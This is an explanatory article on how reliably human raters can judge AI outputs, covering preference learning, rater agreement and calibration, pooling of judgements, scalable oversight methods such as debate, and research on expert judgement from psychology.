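# When human raters can reliably judge AI outputs

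## What it means for a rater to be reliable

A rater is a person who judges an AI system's outputs so that developers can train, evaluate or monitor the system. Some raters are contractors who compare thousands of chatbot replies, and others are specialists hired for their expertise. How reliable they are depends a good deal on what they are judging.

Suppose one rater has to check whether the expenses in an AI system's answer about a household budget add up to the stated total, and another has to judge whether a system's advice to a government on reforming pensions over the next ten years is good. The sum seems much safer to leave to a person. The rater can redo it in a minute, the rules of arithmetic determine in advance what counts as correct, and nothing that happens later can change the answer. The results of the pension advice will be known only after a decade, and by then elections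 and recessions will have affected them too. Nobody will see how the country would have fared without the reform, and people will also disagree about what a good pension system is.

The two requests differ in causal distance, which is how many steps, how much time and how many outside influences lie between the thing judged and the result that would show whether the judgement was right. They also differ in that the sum is precisely quantified, meaning that its answer is a measurement or count under a rule fixed in advance. It may be roughly true that people judge questions well when they are causally close and precisely quantified, and badly otherwise. But a question can easily have one property without the other. A forecast of next decade's inflation, for example, is precisely quantified but very remote. Testing the idea also requires a clearer definition of "reliable" than everyday use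 supplies.

### Where the ratings go

The best-known use of ratings is in training. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) describes the template that developers still follow. A rater sees two replies to the same prompt and picks the better one. From many such choices developers fit a reward model, a second program that gives any reply a score, and then they adjust the AI system so that its replies score higher. The whole procedure goes by the name of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A common formula for getting from choices to scores is the Bradley-Terry model:

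P(raters prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two replies. If raters pick A in 70% of comparisons, the fitted gap between the scores is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The gap is the same whether raters picked A because it was better or because most of them missed the same mistake in it.

Training methods have broadened since RLHF became standard. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that chat-based RLHF data made up the vast majority of the company's alignment training at the time of Claude 4, and that the company now also trains on documents and example conversations that reflect its written principles. Paid workers still do some of the work, including preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing, according to ConductAtlas's quotation from the Claude Opus 4.8 system card (a published safety report).

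People also evaluate finished systems. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed agent systems, 74% of which rely primarily on human evaluation. Even when an AI model does the scoring, developers may check its scores against people's. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) describes a deployed system where a human reviewer labels each sampled conversation without seeing the AI judge's verdict, and another reviewer settles disagreements. Finally, people monitor what AI systems do. In *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI, a government body) expects that automated filters will handle early screening and that any costly response will eventually need a human to confirm it. Nearly everything that person reviews may be fine, which makes it hard to stay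 attentive.

Raters already cannot check some AI outputs directly. Scalable oversight methods supervise AI on such tasks, usually by reducing a question people cannot judge to questions they can. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) illustrates one such method, debate, with a small game. Two debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog, and the judge does not. One debater tells the truth and the other lies. They argue over smaller and smaller patches of the picture, and at the end each may show the judge a single pixel, the only move that cannot be a lie. The debate reduces a question the judge cannot answer to one the judge can settle by looking at a pixel. Without the pixel, the judge could not settle either question. The paper also gives the limiting case: if both debaters have seen a coin land and the judge has no way to check anything, a debate about the result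 is useless.

Humans may do less of this work in future. Irving told Tom Reed on the 80,000 Hours Podcast in June 2026 that the leading labs' plans combine training for good character, close monitoring and a form of scalable oversight in which models supervise themselves. And where a program can check the answer, for example by running code against tests, developers can reward a model without asking a rater. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) address this objection in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, arguing that preference ratings remain central to safety training, personalisation and evaluation. Somebody also still has to decide whether to trust the tests or the supervising model, which can be hard. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that AI safety research is full of "hard-to-supervise fuzzy" tasks, their term for tasks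 that lack clear evaluation criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed.

### Agreement, accuracy, calibration and consistency

When someone calls a group of raters reliable, they may mean any of four things.

Agreement is how often raters give the same answer. It is easy to measure by having two people label the same items and counting the matches. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) reports a typical figure. Trained in-house annotators and members of the public judged 209 pairs of chatbot replies, and the two groups gave the same verdict 70% of the time. If each pair had a correct verdict, at most one group could be right where they differed, so their average accuracy could not exceed 85%. It could be far lower, because both groups could be wrong about everything they agreed on. Many studies instead report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance (0 is the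 level expected by chance, 1 is perfect agreement). In *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026), three expert reviewers assessed 280 runs of an AI-assisted research process and reached a mean kappa of 0.67. The study also used their assessments to determine which runs had failed, so the kappa shows how far the three shared a standard but not how well that standard identifies bad research.

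A rater's accuracy is how often their judgments are right. Measuring it requires ground truth, meaning the correct answer or real quality of each output, established without relying on that rater. Without ground truth, the rater's judgments can't reliably show how accurate the AI system is either. Suppose a system answers 90% of questions correctly, and a rater correctly judges 80% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. The rater will approve 74% of the answers (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2). A flawless rater would approve the same share from a system that is right only 74% of the time. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) makes the general point that when a labeller's reliability is unknown, one noisy human label per output isn't enough to determine a system's accuracy without further assumptions.

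A rater is well calibrated if their stated confidence matches how often they are right. For example, about 80% of the verdicts they give with 80% confidence are correct. A rater who says "fifty-fifty" to every yes-or-no question and is right half the time is calibrated but no more accurate than chance. Developers can use a calibrated rater's confidence to decide which verdicts to rely on. UK AISI proposes testing whether developers get better-behaved models by giving less weight to unsure verdicts or to poorly calibrated raters. Giving less weight to unsure verdicts could do harm if the raters are badly calibrated, because it would amplify their confident mistakes.

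Consistency over time is how often a rater gives the same answer when they judge the same item again. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten participants compare the same pairs of replies twice, three days apart. Choices they had first rated "slightly better" were so inconsistent that the researchers used only the "much better" choices to test models. Ghafouri and colleagues found a more extreme case in PRISM, a public dataset of chatbot ratings. One annotator scored a bare "Hello" and the chatbot's stock greeting on three occasions, giving 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. If an item has a right answer, a rater who changes their answer has been wrong at least once, so inconsistency limits accuracy. But a rater can be perfectly consistent and still measure the wrong thing, for example by always taking "helpful" to mean "informative" when the developer also meant "kind".

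### Random error, systematic error and pooling

The standard remedy for unreliable raters is to use more raters. Whether that works depends on how much of their error is shared. Random error varies between raters or occasions, so pooling judgements reduces it. Raters share systematic error on the same items, and pooling does not remove it.

Suppose five raters answer yes-or-no questions, each is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right whenever three, four or five of them are:

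10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 = 0.837

If five raters each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 70% of the time, and their errors are independent, the majority is right 83.7% of the time. With 25 such raters, it is right about 98% of the time. But if all the raters are right on the same 70% of the questions and wrong on the rest, every vote is unanimous and the majority is right 70% of the time, however many raters there are.

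Real groups probably fall somewhere in between. The last row of the table describes hypothetical raters who do well on four out of five questions and mostly make the same mistake on the fifth.

| How the raters err | One rater is right | Two raters agree | Majority of five is right | Majority of very many is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independently, 70% right on every question | 70% | 58% | 83.7% | nearly 100% |
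| All on the same questions | 70% | 100% | 70% | 70% |
| Independently, 80% right on most questions, 30% right on a fifth of them | 70% | 66% | 78.6% | nearly 80% |

A developer who tested these raters one at a time would see no difference between the groups. Agreement does differ, but anyone who chose the group with the highest agreement would choose the wrong one, because the raters who never disagree gain nothing from pooling. In the mixed case, adding raters makes the majority increasingly likely to be right on the ordinary questions and wrong on the traps. Irving and Askell note that under Condorcet's jury theorem, the general result behind the first row, majority voting makes weakly good judgement strong and weakly bad judgement worse. For example, if five independent raters are each right 40% of the time, their majority is right 32% of the time.

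A rater's personal quirk counts as random error here, even though it is stable. In *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026), one reviewer scored an AI agent's recorded interviews 0.79 standard deviations lower than a colleague did on the same batches, but flagged critical failures less often. The fortnight of the interview explained 1.4% of the variation in scores, and adding the reviewer's identity raised that to 16.2%. Collecting scores from more reviewers would reduce this error, but having the severe reviewer score more interviews would not.

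There is some indirect evidence that rating errors lean in one direction. Ghafouri and colleagues took PluriHarms, a dataset in which annotators score how harmful a prompt is from 0 to 100, and split the annotators by how often they had given conflicting scores to similar prompts. The less consistent half gave scores about 13 points lower. Leaving out highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the prompts. If those annotators had only added noise, removing them should have left the average score about the same. Part of the gap could be an artefact of the scale, because an annotator who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. And since there was no ground truth for harm, the figures do not show which half was more accurate.

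### Questions with a ground truth, and questions without

Anyone can find the ground truth for the household sum and, with more work, for many factual claims. Bridgers (2024), in *Scalable Oversight*, explains that her team at Google DeepMind studied fact-checking partly because the truth there is arguably more objective than it is for judgements of quality or preference. Often the truth exists but nobody has it available. The alignment researcher Jan Leike gives an example in the talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*: whether a human came to harm during a long series of actions by an AI agent. Developers then use proxies, and calling the result a "label" can obscure which proxy they chose. Among the preference benchmarks listed in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), some take their labels from a majority vote, some from a single person, one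 from upvotes on social media, and a few partly from answers that a program can verify.

The pension advice raises both a question of fact, whether it will keep the scheme solvent, and a question of value, whether solvency matters more than the income of today's pensioners. It will be a long time before anyone can answer the question of fact, and no later event will settle the question of value.

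A question about a person's own preferences has no ground truth apart from that person's considered view, but some answers are still better than others. In Irving and Askell's example, someone choosing between a holiday in Alaska and one in Bali may prefer Bali until they learn that their passport won't arrive in time. Irving and Askell suggest using as the standard the answer a person would give after seeing past their biases, with all relevant knowledge and unlimited time to think, which philosophers call reflective equilibrium. Nobody can observe it, and Irving and Askell doubt that it is well defined for real people. They also expect that people would still disagree even if they reached it.

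Raters may sometimes have no opinion on what they are asked to judge. Ghafouri and colleagues point to work by the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many people, asked the same political question months apart, gave close to random answers because they had no opinion and answered anyway. Pooling such answers produces a number that doesn't estimate any real opinion. Researchers can check whether a rater gives the same answer when asked again, or when the question is reworded without changing its meaning. One PluriHarms annotator failed the rewording check, scoring a request for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls at 100 and a near-equivalent request at 0.

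### The research programme

Irving and Askell, then both at OpenAI, wrote their 2019 paper because they thought the field was neglecting the reliability of human raters. One plan for making AI systems safe was to ask people many questions about what is better or worse and train on the answers, and they saw several reasons why the answers would be wrong. People have biases and lack specialist knowledge, and some problems take more thinking than a person can do. What counts as correct may also depend on a community's customs. How much each of these matters is an empirical question, and they proposed to study it through experiments that used people in place of AI systems.

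Choosing tasks for such experiments is difficult because developers most want human judgement where there is no other source of truth, so nobody can tell whether the judgement was right. Irving and Askell proposed starting with questions to which the experimenters know the answer and the judge does not. Their own trials were informal, and they claimed little for them. The honest debater usually won the cat-and-dog game, but they noticed that a judge could spoil the game by demanding a quick list of details, which a human liar struggles to invent. In a debate between experts on theoretical computer science, the lay judge sided with the liar after misunderstanding the question. Bowman and colleagues later made the approach more specific in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022). Their method, which researchers call sandwiching, uses tasks on which specialists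 succeed while unaided laypeople and current AI systems fail, so that the specialists can supply the ground truth.

Irving and Askell asked social scientists, among other things, which kinds of questions people are better at answering. They thought a partial answer would be useful, because if people turn out to be bad judges of some matters, developers can rephrase the questions or train AI systems to admit uncertainty on those matters.

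Irving later became chief scientist at UK AISI, and the institute's agenda takes its list of problems partly from his earlier work with Askell. UK AISI asks how to design evaluation so that raters' systematic errors do the least damage, and it lists limited attention, cognitive biases, flawed reasoning and moral blind spots among the sources of those errors. It considers a demanding case, in which the AI model knows more about the task than the raters do. For example, the model may write code that raters can't tell will run just by reading it. UK AISI also assumes that each output has a real quality that someone could in theory know, which fits the sum and the factual half of the pension advice but fits pure matters of preference poorly. Among other things, it wants to find out whether it helps to pool raters, let them talk before they vote, or give them more time per item.

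In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, several of them at the institute, sort the difficulties into five bottlenecks. People's judgements are biased and shift with context, and their values differ and are open to dispute. They can review only so much material carefully, they have trouble working out what would have happened otherwise, and they may lack the expertise to verify what they are shown. The rater with the pension advice faces all five, while the rater with the household budget will probably face only the limit on attention, and only when there are thousands of budgets to check.

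## Practice, feedback and dependable cues

A rater can check a household sum by redoing it on paper, but most professional judgements can't be checked this way when they are made. People rely on experience instead, which teaches some of them a great deal and others very little. The best-known account of this difference is *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009), written by two psychologists who had expected to disagree about it.

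Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career running experiments in which intuition failed. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, he assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell how each would do. He stayed sure even after statistics from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value. Gary Klein studied the commanders of firefighting companies, who have to act before they can compare options. He found that they usually thought of a single plan, imagined it unfolding, and changed it if they saw a problem, and that this worked well.

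### Two conditions for skill

Kahneman and Klein adopt Herbert Simon's definition of skilled intuition as recognition. A cue in the situation brings back something the person has learned, and that supplies the answer. For this to work, the environment has to contain valid cues, meaning stable relationships between what a person can observe and what happens next. The person also needs a chance to learn these cues through long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback.

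Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit met both conditions. Some of them could tell that an infant was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests came back positive, but at first they could not say how. The researchers Crandall and Getchell-Reiter asked them about particular incidents and identified the signs they used. Some of the signs had not yet appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

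An environment can have valid cues and still be uncertain. Good poker players lose many hands, but they get better at finding favourable bets. Share prices are different, because if public information could predict a price, the price would already reflect it. So Kahneman and Klein would trust an experienced nurse's judgment of an infant more than an experienced trader's judgment of a stock.

That comparison fits poorly with the idea that people judge best what is causally close and precisely quantified. Tomorrow's share price is only a day away and is a number fixed by a clear rule, yet experience should hardly help anyone predict it. The nurse's sense that an infant looks ill is not a measurement. Closeness and precision may still matter because they affect learning. A person who waits ten years for an outcome gets little practice, and measuring a result under a fixed rule leaves less room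 to argue about who was right.

A rater's confidence is a poor substitute for checking these conditions. According to Kahneman and Klein, people feel confident when their information is consistent, even if it is weak and redundant. This is another reason to measure raters' calibration before giving their confident verdicts extra weight.

### Which professions have it

The psychologist James Shanteau had noticed earlier that two groups of researchers were reaching opposite conclusions about experts. Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, argued that they had been studying different kinds of expert. Decision researchers looked mainly at fields that deal with human behaviour, such as clinical psychology, while cognitive scientists looked at fields with stable subject matter, such as physics. His review sorted professions by how well their experienced members performed:

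| Performance | Professions |
|---|---|
| Good | Livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters, insurance analysts |
| Poor | Stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors, intelligence analysts |
| Good at some tasks, poor at others | Nurses, physicians, auditors |

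The professions in the top row tend to have predictable outcomes, plenty of practice and good feedback, and the thing they judge usually doesn't change. Shanteau also considered it favourable when a task can be broken into parts and when some objective analysis is available. Soil judges have nearly all of these features, while psychiatrists have few. Because the features usually occur together, the table can't show which of them improve judgment.

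For anyone hiring raters, the most useful finding is probably that nurses, physicians and auditors are skilled at some of their tasks and not at others. Auditors, for example, may be skilled with hard data such as accounts receivable and much weaker at spotting signs of fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is the rule. It produces overconfidence, because people who get good feedback on some of their work feel equally competent at the rest. A programmer who reliably finds bugs in AI-written code may have had little chance to learn to judge whether code will be easy to maintain in five years. If a developer hires that programmer to rate both, the two sets of ratings will look equally authoritative.

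Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, report a consensus since the 1990s that expertise in decision making exists but develops only under conditions that researchers can specify. Researchers agree less about how much feedback contributes to it.

### Feedback that teaches the wrong lesson

Early in the twentieth century, a physician in a New York hospital became known for diagnosing typhoid before other doctors could detect it, but he was infecting the patients he diagnosed. He examined patients by feeling their tongues and did not wash his hands between them, so the ones he picked out did go on to develop typhoid. He had plenty of cases and clear feedback, but every case made him more confident in a skill he did not have.

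The psychologist Robin Hogarth used this story to introduce what he called wicked learning environments, where feedback is missing, poor or misleading. In a kind environment, feedback is plentiful and accurate, and connects outcomes to the relevant judgements. Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015), in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, later made the distinction more exact by asking whether the information in the setting where a person learns matches the information in the setting where they apply the lesson.

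Their main example is a personnel manager who selects applicants with a test. If past and present applicants are alike, and the manager has seen how all sorts of applicants perform, the environment is kind, even if the test predicts performance only roughly. It becomes wicked if the manager hires only high scorers and never learns how low scorers would have done. It is also wicked if the pool of applicants changes without the manager noticing, or if the people hired get excellent mentors and the manager credits the test for their success. In the worst case, the manager relies on something unrelated to performance, such as appearance.

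Chance mismatches harm learning less than systematic ones because they even out as a person sees more cases. More cases may not help a manager who sees only the people who passed the test. However, Hogarth and colleagues point out that a person can predict worse in a kind environment with a lot of noise than in some wicked ones.

AI rating could easily go wrong in similar ways. If a developer investigates only the outputs that raters flag, nobody learns about the faults the raters missed. Raters who learned to spot one model's mistakes may also keep looking for the same signs when a newer model makes different mistakes.

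### The lens model

Psychologists have a way to separate a judge's skill from the difficulty of the task. It comes from Egon Brunswik's lens model, in which a person judges something unseen by means of several visible cues. A pathologist, for example, may estimate how long a patient will survive from features of a biopsy slide. Researchers fit one linear formula that predicts the real outcome from the cues, and another that predicts the person's judgements from the same cues. The lens model equation then gives the person's accuracy:

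Achievement = G × Re × Rs + C × √(1 − Re²) × √(1 − Rs²)

Every term is a correlation, so 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no linear relationship.

- Achievement is the correlation between the person's judgements and the real outcomes.
- Re is the predictability of the environment, or how closely the best linear formula can match the outcome using these cues.
- Rs is the person's consistency, or how closely a linear formula using the same cues can reproduce their judgements.
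- G is matching, the correlation between the predictions of the two formulas. It is high if the person gives each cue about the weight it deserves.
- C is the correlation between what the two formulas leave unexplained. It is positive if the person has noticed something real that the formulas omit, such as an extra cue or a telling combination.

If a person has G = 0.9, Rs = 0.8 and C = 0, the second half of the equation is zero. In a predictable environment with Re = 0.9, their achievement is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 0.65. With the same skill in an environment where Re is only 0.4, their achievement is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.8, or about 0.29.

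Training also helps less in the unpredictable environment. If the same person learned to weigh every cue perfectly and consistently, achievement would rise from 0.65 to 0.90 where Re is 0.9, but only from 0.29 to 0.40 where Re is 0.4. To do better than that, they would need information that the formula lacks. With C = 0.3, their achievement in the unpredictable environment would be about 0.45 even without training, so a modest amount of knowledge from outside the formula can help more than perfect use of the cues.

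*Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) collected lens model results for 259 tasks from 78 papers, covering almost 320,000 judgements. On average, achievement was 0.55, matching 0.81, consistency 0.80 and predictability 0.79. Across all tasks, people matched the cues about as well and were about as consistent in unpredictable environments as in predictable ones. In the field studies, though, consistency and predictability correlated at 0.52. So outside the laboratory, people in unpredictable environments may have weaker cues and also use them less consistently.

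Karelaia and Hogarth found that achievement rose by an average of 0.18 between the first and last blocks of trials in the 163 tasks that allowed this comparison. They found no evidence that telling people the outcome of each case helped, but information about how the cues related to the outcome did help. The product of matching and consistency rose by 0.35 among people who got this information and by 0.28 among people who got no feedback, although the groups started from different levels.

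This does not refute Kahneman and Klein, since the average task had about a hundred learning trials and a nurse has years of practice. But it suggests that people learn poorly from single outcomes when the cues are noisy, because a sound judgement sometimes turns out wrong and the person can't tell whether to change anything. Explaining to raters which features tend to go with errors might therefore help more than marking their verdicts right or wrong.

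Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann (2013), in *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, left out studies that gave people feedback during the task, because they thought this closer to ordinary working life. Average achievement in their 31 studies was 0.39, or 0.45 after they corrected for measurement error and similar flaws. The individual tasks varied enormously:

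| Who judged what | Correlation with the real outcome |
|---|---|
| Four forecasters (two experts, two students): temperature up to 24 hours ahead | 0.96 |
| The same four: rain or snow up to 24 hours ahead | 0.71 to 0.74 |
| 43 bank loan officers: which companies would go bankrupt | 0.51 |
| Seven meteorologists: hail, judged from radar scans | 0.43 |
| 30 psychologists and psychiatrists: violence by patients within seven days | 0.12 |
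| 38 security analysts: returns on securities | 0.12 |
| Three pathologists: survival with Hodgkin's disease, judged from biopsy slides | −0.001 |

How soon an outcome occurs does not by itself explain how well experts predict it. The psychologists and psychiatrists did little better than chance at predicting violence within a week of admission, though few outcomes in psychiatry come sooner and staff can record whether violence occurred. Weather forecasters predicted temperature far better than hail, though both are physical events in the near future.

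Professional experience doesn't explain it either. Students had an average achievement of 0.40 and experts 0.37, and after the corrections the two groups were practically equal. After allowing for differences between the tasks, Karelaia and Hogarth likewise found that experts were more consistent than novices but not more accurate. These results show that a job title is weak evidence of accuracy, but not that a student could replace a particular expert, because experts and students mostly judged different things in these studies.

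### Weather forecasters and physicians

A correlation shows whether someone's judgements rise and fall with the outcomes, but researchers have to measure calibration to find out whether that person's stated probabilities are right. Two groups of professionals who regularly deal with uncertainty make a good comparison.

The US National Weather Service has routinely given the public probabilities of rain or snow since 1965, according to *The Use of Credible Intervals in Temperature Forecasting*. Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler studied how well forecasters could do this and whether they could extend the practice. *Subjective Probability Forecasting Experiments in Meteorology* (1974) describes experiments in four of the service's forecast offices. Forecasters in St Louis estimated how the chance of rain differed between points in their area. Forecasters in Denver gave a temperature range and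 the probability that the temperature would fall inside it.

In *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, Murphy and Winkler (1977) concluded from everyday forecasts and experiments that forecasters can give reliable (well-calibrated) probabilities for both precipitation and temperature.

Physicians at an outpatient clinic did less well when treating patients who might have pneumonia. *Physicians' Use of Probabilistic Information in a Real Clinical Setting* (Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead, reprinted 2009) found that the physicians overestimated the probability of the disease. But they were sensitive to how much the presence or absence of each symptom should count, and they seemed to take proper account of how common pneumonia was.

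Someone can therefore read the evidence well and still give the wrong number. Suppose a physician estimates a 60% chance of pneumonia for patients in a group where 20% have it, and a 30% chance for patients in a group where 10% have it. A clinic could use these estimates to decide whom to X-ray first, because they rank the groups correctly, but they are three times too high as estimates of how many patients are ill. If raters scored the risk of AI outputs in this way, a developer could use the scores to choose which outputs to inspect but not to decide whether the system is safe enough to release.

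Christensen-Szalanski's *Two Studies of Good Clinical Judgment* reports that most of the physicians seemed to have a cut-off probability above which they treated the patient as having pneumonia, but that the cut-off varied a great deal from one physician to another. Two physicians could therefore agree on the probability that a patient had pneumonia and still make different diagnoses. Raters who must label an output "safe" or "unsafe" could disagree for the same reason, and also asking them how likely the output is to be unsafe would reveal this.

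Feedback is the obvious explanation for the contrast in calibration. *Is teaching a 'wicked' game?* (Didau, 2015) recounts that Hogarth used a meteorologist as his example of someone in a kind environment and an emergency-room physician as his example of someone in a wicked one. The forecaster soon finds out whether it rained, but Kaufmann and colleagues note that physicians often get no feedback, because patients go elsewhere or don't come back, and some diagnoses never become certain.

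But the two jobs differ in more than feedback. Missing a case of pneumonia can be far worse than ordering an unnecessary X-ray, so physicians may give high estimates out of caution. Forecasters also routinely state probabilities in their work. The comparison is therefore consistent with the feedback explanation, but it doesn't show that feedback caused the difference.

### Experts against formulas

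In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared predictions by people, mostly clinical psychologists, with predictions by simple statistical formulas. The predictions covered outcomes such as academic success, violence and patient relapse. The formulas were more accurate in almost every study, even though they used only part of the information the clinicians had. Kahneman and Klein also report a much larger review from 2000, by Grove and colleagues, of 136 comparisons, mainly in clinical psychology and medicine. Formulas did better in 63 and clinicians in 8, with no difference in the other 65.

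Much of the formulas' advantage comes from consistency. In a study Lewis Goldberg published in 1970, 29 clinicians judged from personality test profiles whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg fitted a formula to each clinician's judgements and then used it on new cases. Although each formula was based only on one clinician's judgements, it was almost always more accurate than that clinician because it applied the clinician's policy the same way every time.

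In the lens model, this sets Rs to 1. The person in the worked example would improve from 0.65 to 0.81 in the predictable environment. The average gain across the tasks that Karelaia and Hogarth collected was smaller, from 0.55 to 0.64, partly because replacing a person with a linear formula also discards any of their knowledge that the formula doesn't capture.

Klein's school has a reasonable defence of experts. Its researchers compare professionals with the best people in the field, while Meehl's successors compare them with the best possible use of the data. Both sides can be right about the same person, because an experienced clinician can be better than a novice and worse than a formula. Using a formula also requires knowing which variables matter, a measurable outcome, a supply of similar cases, and an expectation that conditions will stay much the same. The intensive care nurses were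 using signs that nobody could have put into a formula, because nobody had written them down. Some physicians are also good at noticing that a case fits no familiar category.

Kahneman and Klein agree that Meehl's results do not show that people are inept. The tasks mostly had weak cues, and the formulas were often wrong too. None of the studies clearly showed clinicians missing a strong cue that a formula captured. People usually find strong, simple cues if they get enough practice and fast feedback.

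People also do worse than formulas when the environment is so predictable that nearly every case is easy, because their attention occasionally lapses. This applies to checking thousands of AI-generated household budgets, where each judgement is simple and a program should make it.

Developers often need human raters because there is no measurable outcome to build a formula on, but that also leaves the raters with nothing to learn from. Klein's defence of expert judgment is strongest for people like fire commanders, who work in situations too varied for a formula but still see what happens to the building.

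### What a paid rater can learn from

To tell raters whether they were right, an employer needs something to compare their verdicts with. If the output is a sum, or code with good tests, the employer can check whether it is correct. For the helpfulness of a reply or the quality of a research plan, the employer is more likely to rely on someone else's opinion, such as a senior reviewer's verdict or the majority view. Raters may also get no feedback at all.

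A rater who gets feedback from the majority learns to predict other raters, even though that feedback can be as quick, frequent and unambiguous as a learner needs. Suppose an employer marks each rater against the majority of five colleagues. On ordinary questions each colleague is right 80% of the time and their majority is right 94% of the time, so the marks are mostly sound. On trap questions each colleague is right only 30% of the time and the majority is wrong 84% of the time, so a rater who answers correctly will usually be marked wrong.

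If raters learn from these marks, their agreement will rise on both ordinary and trap questions. Their accuracy may rise on the ordinary questions but fall on the traps, and an employer who tracks only agreement will see steady improvement and miss any such fall.

The lens model literature contains a similar substitution. Some of the medical studies in the collection by Kaufmann and colleagues had no outcome to use, so they took a doctor's opinion as the correct answer. In one, 13 physicians judged the severity of heart failure, and their judgements had a correlation of 0.62 with those of a single other physician. That correlation would be the same even if the single physician had been wrong about what makes heart failure severe. It is much higher than the pathologists' −0.001, but the pathologists' judgements were compared with a much harder standard, the number of months their patients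 lived.

Klein's school accepts peer judgement as a way to identify experts, provided evidence links the peers' consensus to objectively successful performance. Firefighters can use how far a fire spread as evidence, but raters of pension advice have nothing comparable for many years.

An employer can supply some of the missing evidence by mixing in questions whose answers it has established independently and telling raters how they did. This works best if the planted questions include traps. It also depends on the match between learning and use that Hogarth and colleagues describe. Questions with known answers tend to be the ones somebody could check, so raters who do well on them may have learned little about the rest.

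## Judging causes and consequences, near and remote

Many questions that nobody can check in time are about consequences. Suppose a rater has to judge an AI system's advice that a city make its buses free to reduce traffic. The claim has several steps: more people take the bus, fewer of them drive, the roads clear, and no new drivers fill the space. As with the pension advice, the results will come late and will also depend on other things, such as fuel prices and new housing.

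Causal distance depends on the number of steps, the delay, the outside influences and the chance of seeing the result. These usually change together, but the evidence suggests that they don't all do the same harm to raters' judgment.

### How errors compound

If a rater judges each step correctly with probability p, and the errors are independent, the chance of getting all n steps right is pⁿ. For five steps at 90% each, the chance is 0.9⁵, or about 59%.

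| Steps in the chain | Each step right 90% of the time | Each step right 95% of the time | Each step right 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 95% | 99% |
| 5 | 59% | 77% | 95% |
| 10 | 35% | 60% | 90% |
| 20 | 12% | 36% | 82% |

The independence assumption matters. A five-step chain could be right 90% of the time if the rater's mistakes all fall in the same few chains, but only 50% of the time if no chain contains more than one mistake. People can also reach a correct conclusion by faulty reasoning. If mistakes are independent and each one reverses a yes-or-no conclusion, two mistakes cancel out, and the conclusion of the five-step chain is right 66% of the time.

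The calculation also assumes that the rater can't check anything along the way. A driver on a long trip makes thousands of small steering judgements, and many are slightly off, but the driver sees the effect of each one and corrects it. Long chains are dangerous when an early mistake goes unnoticed and every later step depends on it.

Outside influences compound in a similar way, but better reasoning doesn't remove them. Suppose a plan will work unless an outside event ruins it, and the chance of such an event is 10% each year. The plan then has a 35% chance of surviving ten years. A good rater may know that figure and still be unable to tell whether this particular plan will survive.

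### The next few seconds

People constantly predict what nearby objects will do, so closeness should help their judgment most with these predictions. In *Simulation as an engine of physical scene understanding* (Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum, 2013), 13 people judged whether each of 60 towers of ten blocks would fall, and they were right 66% of the time.

The researchers compared these answers with a computer simulation of the physics. When the simulation used the exact position of every block, its predictions correlated with people's average answers at 0.64. When it ran each tower repeatedly with the blocks slightly displaced and a force like a light tap applied, the correlation rose to 0.92. People seem to understand fairly well how blocks fall but to perceive the blocks' positions imprecisely.

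One tower looked precarious but was balanced, and people judged it to be among the least stable. Asking more people would not have helped, because they shared the error. Participants also didn't improve with feedback, even though they judged each tower six times and saw after every answer whether it fell. Another ten people who got no feedback gave almost the same answers on average. The feedback was quick and clear, but it couldn't sharpen the participants' eyesight, and they had probably learned most of what they could about falling objects long before the experiment. The towers were also harder to judge than most everyday cases, since real stacks of dishes are usually either clearly stable or clearly unstable.

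People do worse on some problems that look simpler. In studies that Michael McCloskey and colleagues began around 1980, people looked at a drawing of a curved tube, seen from above, and drew the path a ball would take after leaving it. The ball goes straight because nothing pushes it sideways once it leaves the tube. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, many people, including physics students, expect it to keep curving. McCloskey and Alfonso Caramazza concluded that people hold a pre-Newtonian theory of motion, in which a moving object carries an "impetus" that keeps it on its path.

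That conclusion may be too strong. Battaglia and colleagues point out that most participants in the early studies usually answered correctly. Kaiser, Jonides and Alexander (1986), in *Intuitive reasoning about abstract and familiar physics problems*, found that college students did better on a familiar version of the curved-tube problem. But people can also be wrong about familiar events. Most people have thrown a ball many times, yet Hecht and Bertamini (2000) found that up to half of their participants believed a ball keeps speeding up after it leaves the thrower's hand.

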